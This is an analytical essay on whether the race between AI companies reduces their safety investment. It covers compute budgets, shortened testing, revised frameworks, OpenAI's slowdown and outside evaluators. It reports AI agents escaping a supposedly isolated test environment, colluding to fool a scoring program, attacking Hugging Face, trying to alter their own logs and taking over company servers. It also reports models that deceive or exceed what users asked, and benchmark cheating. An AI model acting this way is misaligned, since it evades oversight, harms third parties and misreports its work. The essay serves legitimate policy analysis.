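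In almost every case, accidents led governments to spend more money on safety, hire inspectors or stop work, even when a rival was close. This pattern partly reflects which accidents people remember, because those that change nothing seldom become famous. Goldsboro suggests that governments don't always learn from accidents. The effect can also wear off, as it did at NASA between Challenger and Columbia.

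The end of a rivalry had no such consistent effect. Safety declined at NASA and improved in the nuclear arsenal, probably because the rivalry had affected safety differently in each. NASA's safety staff depended on a budget that Congress had approved in order to beat the Soviet Union, so they lost their jobs when the budget shrank. The military's bombs were dangerous largely because it wanted them ready to use, so they became safer when readiness mattered less.

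States therefore show both patterns found among companies. They neglect safety when they lack money for it and when they feel they lack time, and a threat from a rival tends to bring in more money but increase the time pressure. American AI policy in 2026 fits this description. The government still asked for reviews and audits despite its fear of China, but that fear shortened the reviews, and neither the June order nor the September accord requires a company to wait for a good result before releasing a model.

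## What AI companies have done as the race tightened

The leading AI companies are rich and compete fiercely, so the spare-money view predicts that they will invest heavily in safety, while the race view predicts that they will invest little. Anthropic, for example, had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

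Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened some of their safety promises while growing richer, which fits the view that competition reduces safety investment. But in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked another company, OpenAI halted some of its most important training without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### What the companies spend

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was supposed to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI had just disbanded the team, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to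 shiny products".

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it did not cover anything OpenAI bought later. Suppose the company had 1,000 chips in mid-2023 and set aside 200. If its stock of chips then doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes, it would have 16,000 after two years, and the 200 would be 1.25% of the total.

Lack of money doesn't explain the broken promise well, since investors were eager to fund OpenAI. But chips were scarce, and any that went to the team couldn't be used to train new models or serve ChatGPT's users. A company gives up more by reserving chips for safety when customer demand grows, as well as when pressure from rivals does. As in the metal mines, a boom could have reduced safety investment even without a race.

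Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the company's roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AGI had left. He described people giving up one by one, not a round of redundancies, so the departures suggest a loss of confidence in the company more clearly than a cut in its safety budget.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12%. Both figures cover the same week, so they don't show a trend.

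The 6% is close to the 5% that Gan assumes, but Gan's figure is a share of a laboratory's total computing power. If Anthropic used half its chips for research and half for customers, safety research would take 3% of the total. But the estimate probably leaves out safeguards that run while customers use a model. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes one such safeguard, filters against prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. In Anthropic's early tests, the filters cut the success rate of these prompts from 86% to 4.4%, but they used a meaningful amount of computing power and blocked some harmless requests.

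OpenAI now also uses other AI systems to monitor its most capable models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. Because this figure is relative to the monitored models' use, it isn't comparable to the 20% promised in 2023. If the monitored work took up a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring it would take only another 2% of the company's total.

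One week at Anthropic and one kind of safeguard at OpenAI are not enough for an outsider to establish a trend. American law requires companies to describe their finances to investors in a share prospectus, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the first from a company whose reputation rests largely on safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic spends on reducing the danger.

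Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the company has tailored its message to investors, who want to hear about growth. Companies have an incentive to emphasise caution when they speak to regulators, so neither kind of statement can replace a published safety budget.

The prospectus is more useful on whether Anthropic lacks money. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and it brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its cash would cover only about 16% of that, so Anthropic depends on continued growth. A shortage of money can't explain its recent choices, but one could develop if revenue fell.

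### Days instead of months

The clearest reports of reduced safety investment concern testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models for dangers, down from several months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models ahead of competitors. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

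OpenAI responded that it had automated many tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the change, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Testers might need nine weeks to stumble on an unexpected ability, and they would miss it if the model were released after two.

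The Financial Times report covers one company at one time and relies on anonymous sources. Still, rivalry explains the shorter tests better than the alternatives. Incidents and new laws should have led to longer tests, and OpenAI had enough money to wait. Managers may have changed their view of the risk after experience with earlier models convinced them that long tests found little, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

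### Rules that depend on what rivals do

That same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. Fortune (2025) describes a new provision that lets OpenAI change its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model with weaker protection. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

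This is close to a written commitment to a race to the bottom, but the last condition limits it. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI's stand at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 without breaking its promise, but not to 4. If the rival had made the same promise, OpenAI's cut would not justify the rival going below 4. The companies would therefore not push one another to zero, but the least careful company's safeguards would determine how far the others could lower theirs.

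How much danger such an adjustment adds depends on what the safeguards are meant to prevent. If a rival's model already helps criminals make a weapon, withholding the same help achieves little, because the criminals can use the other model. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each careless developer adds to the risk, so a rival's carelessness doesn't justify a company's own. For example, two systems with independent 10% chances of causing a disaster carry a combined risk of 19%.

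The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion and manipulation as a risk category. OpenAI stopped testing new models for these abilities before release and said it would handle the problem through its terms of use and by monitoring for abuse. A changed view of the risk is a reasonable explanation. Fortune notes that chatbots are highly persuasive but not always harmfully so, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with them led people to question conspiracy theories. Dropping a test also saves time before a release, so rivalry may have made the new view more attractive.

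In February 2026, Anthropic limited its promise to delay dangerous models to cases where it has a significant lead over rivals. Under the old policy, it had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe, but had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It said tests had not clearly shown whether a model was dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that governments had become more interested in growth than in regulation, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be difficult or impossible without action by the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that promising to stop alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

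The first of these reasons is about evidence and might have led Anthropic to change its policy even without rivals. The others matter only if a rival would continue. Anthropic was growing quickly at the time, so a shortage of money was not why it loosened its promise. Its policy change is probably the AI industry's best-documented example of a company making safety depend on being ahead.

Such a promise may also achieve little. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's managers agreed, they no longer believed they had a significant lead, so the promise did not bind them.

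The new policy also added safety work. Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to letting outsiders review some of these reports. This work takes staff time but rarely makes a company fall behind its rivals. Anthropic kept the precautions that were compatible with staying competitive and made the one most likely to slow it down depend on its lead, which is what we would expect if rivalry mainly threatens residual safety.

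In that same period, Anthropic gave up business on principle when it refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of them. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of AI. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Customers rewarded a stand that made headlines, though few would have noticed a clause about when the company delays a model.

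Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, told Axios that the companies themselves were to blame for the race. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

The law has since begun to support some of these promises. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet a Californian law on advanced AI and the EU's code. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework and evaluate the dangers of their models. A company therefore can't quietly abandon its framework, even under heavy competition. These laws are a good explanation for why every leading company still publishes such documents, but they don't explain delays well because they mostly don't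 require them.

### Everyone would slow down if the others did

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would support slowing down if every competitor joined. Others in the industry repeated the offer over the following months. On June 4 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause AI development so that safety research could catch up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that this would require the cooperation of rival companies and governments.

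In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean regulating when developers may build AI above a given level of ability. By July 28 the letter had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected trouble at work.

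OpenAI has also said it will argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors in its prospectus that it would not take on most of the letter's programme alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, it also said it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI research.

Statements like these match Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm would stop if the other did and neither wants to go first. But a company with no intention of slowing down could make the same offer to improve its reputation, since it would have to act only if others accepted. The employees' signatures are somewhat better evidence, because hundreds of people signed a request that could lower the value of their own shares.

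OpenAI then did slow down alone, which makes the claim that nobody can do so look exaggerated.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests how well AI agents can break into computer systems. In early July 2026, OpenAI was running it on many agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents got out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

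OpenAI let investigators from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the attack developed:

1. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
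2. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored their performance. Some ran experiments that could have spoiled their own results so that the others would learn from them.
3. To find out how the scoring program worked, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. They seemed to care more about this than about stealing the answers.
4. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had solved the task.

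Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action.

OpenAI then made a series of decisions that slowed its work, though it released a major model between them:

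| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped its most advanced models from running code or using online tools on its research computers, then restored this access step by step |
| August 7 | Concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a critical level of hacking ability |
| August 18 | Announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold |
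| September | Released GPT-6 Astra, then paused training a second time |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI said its new security rules had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research." Alarms about a model's behaviour now go at once to the safety, security and research teams, who must stop the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. When OpenAI published these changes, many research tasks were still paused until they met the new standard, and safety research was first in the queue.

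The timing makes the incident the most natural explanation for the slowdown. Competition had not eased between June and August, and OpenAI gave the break-in and the warning signs in Astra as its reasons. But politicians were also pressing the company. TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down. The two explanations are hard to separate because the politicians were reacting to the same incident. But some of the measures, including the restrictions OpenAI imposed immediately after the attack, came before the threat.

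A changed view of the risk was also a factor. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack without human help. Pachocki described an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly because other developers would soon have such models.

Much of this spending protected OpenAI. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents took over a group of OpenAI's own research servers (Lovely, 2026, *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*). A company whose tools may seize its computers has a strong commercial reason to lock them down. OpenAI's response is therefore good evidence that danger makes firms safer when they are among the victims, as the US Navy was when it lost the Thresher, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept the same delays to prevent harm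 only to other people.

Lovely also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had trained Astra with a technique that makes models more capable but harder to understand. AI companies had avoided such methods until then. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the break-in, wrote that this might be "the single worst development" for AI safety so far.

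If the report is right, OpenAI was spending heavily on systems that read its models' reasoning while making that reasoning harder to read. A budget would show only the spending. The technique might make Astra more dangerous than its predecessors even with far more spending on monitoring, and rivals have a reason to copy the technique because it makes models more capable.

### A model that stayed on the shelf

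OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within about a month of announcing the slowdown. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, calls the company's pace that autumn "breakneck", with two more models following in the same month and GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

Ruiz reports in *Did OpenAI lose control?* that OpenAI paused training again after agents escaped from a closed environment and probed government websites. On September 28 the company confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*.

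OpenAI withheld a finished, improved version of its best model even though competitors were close behind. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a race always drives safety down. No law required OpenAI to withhold the model, and the White House Accord came a day later.

However, the cancellation may tell us little about residual safety. GPT-6.1 Astra's main selling point was to be its ability to work without supervision, and businesses will not let a model work unsupervised on their files if it lies about what it has done or opens applications without permission. Tsoy's travel agencies train their chatbots for the same reason. OpenAI might have cancelled the model even if it had cared only about sales, particularly since its customers had read about a break-in two months earlier.

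The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited for a better Astra perhaps a few weeks longer than OpenAI had planned. That month, in a post called "Managing frontier AI risk", OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check how quickly it would have released models otherwise. A few weeks is much shorter than the delay of more than four years that the common rule causes in Gan's model.

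OpenAI did wait, but competition probably limited how long it was willing to do so. A profitable company with no competitors might have held the model back for a year, or it might have decided, as a monopolist mine owner could, that a year's sales were too much to lose.

### Outside inspectors and three dismissals

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could show rivals whether a company is keeping its word. OpenAI and Anthropic both began admitting such evaluators in late 2026.

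METR's investigation of the break-in had been a limited start. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, and the takeover of its own servers was outside the investigation's scope. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for experiments. It said that anything important OpenAI had removed from the published report was noted in the report, and it praised the company for sharing more records when the investigators pointed out gaps.

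In October Anthropic went further, announcing in "An update on independent evaluators" that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can ask for narrow cuts. OpenAI followed in mid-November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

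The timing of Anthropic's announcement is limited evidence against the idea that firms invest in safety only when they are ahead. Anthropic made it two weeks after a quarter in which it had lost ground to OpenAI, and just before it offered shares to the public. The evidence is limited because inspectors do little to slow a company's progress and may help it win over customers and regulators. They would slow it substantially only if they found a reason to stop.

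Inspectors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the agreements with evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

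The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged its staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sides with the researchers in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and argues that the case shows the danger of letting companies supervise themselves.

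Outsiders can't tell from these statements what the researchers shared or whether the rules they supposedly broke were reasonable. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals are weak evidence about its investment in safety, since a company may need to protect secrets from rivals and thieves. If the researchers are right, OpenAI reduced the flow of information that outside inspectors depend on while promising more inspection. Even on OpenAI's account, a cautious employee might now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. Rivalry could contribute to this, because a company has more to fear from disclosures when its secrets are worth more to competitors.

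Going public may bring another kind of pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes the choice between serving shareholders and keeping control in the founders' hands. Caskey and Ozel found that American firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries, and Anthropic will now have forecasts to meet. In Mowshowitz's reading, its founders have partly protected themselves through a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company. They can therefore accept a bad quarter for the sake of safety, though the shares don't require them to.

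### What the cheating rates measure

If the companies' safety spending is mostly hidden, their models' behaviour might offer indirect evidence of it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing safety tests of models from many developers. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team still needed and finished without reporting it.

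| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table doesn't support the view that OpenAI and Anthropic are more careful because they are ahead, while xAI cuts corners to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven best results, but Google is also one of the leading companies, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than any of the four models that anyone can download, whose rates ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Cheating rates also differ by a factor of almost eight among Google's own models, which the company's position in the race can't explain.

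Cheating rates don't measure safety spending either. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic's safety budget is unlikely to have more than tripled between the two. CyberScoop reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found no link between a model's capability and how readily it cheated, and that the institute's researchers suspect training methods explain the differences. A developer that finds a better method may reduce cheating at little cost, while another spends heavily on a method that fails.

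Some of the gaps may also be due to chance. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not really differ from Gemini 4 Neon. And the ranking depends on which danger is tested. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted by an attacker.

Another test can give a very different impression of the same developer. Earlier in 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its tests of what models can do.

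Customers also notice and dislike it when a model cheats, so competition gives developers a reason to reduce cheating. A low cheating rate is evidence that a company has improved its product, but much weaker evidence that it has taken precautions customers never see, such as waiting to study a finished model or keeping the model's reasoning readable.

OpenAI's results are still striking, because its agents had cheated on an unusually large scale only four months earlier. The company may have corrected the fault that led to the break-in. It may also have trained its models to avoid the kinds of cheating that people test for. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes them hard to train on directly, but a developer can write similar ones. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies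 it ranks.
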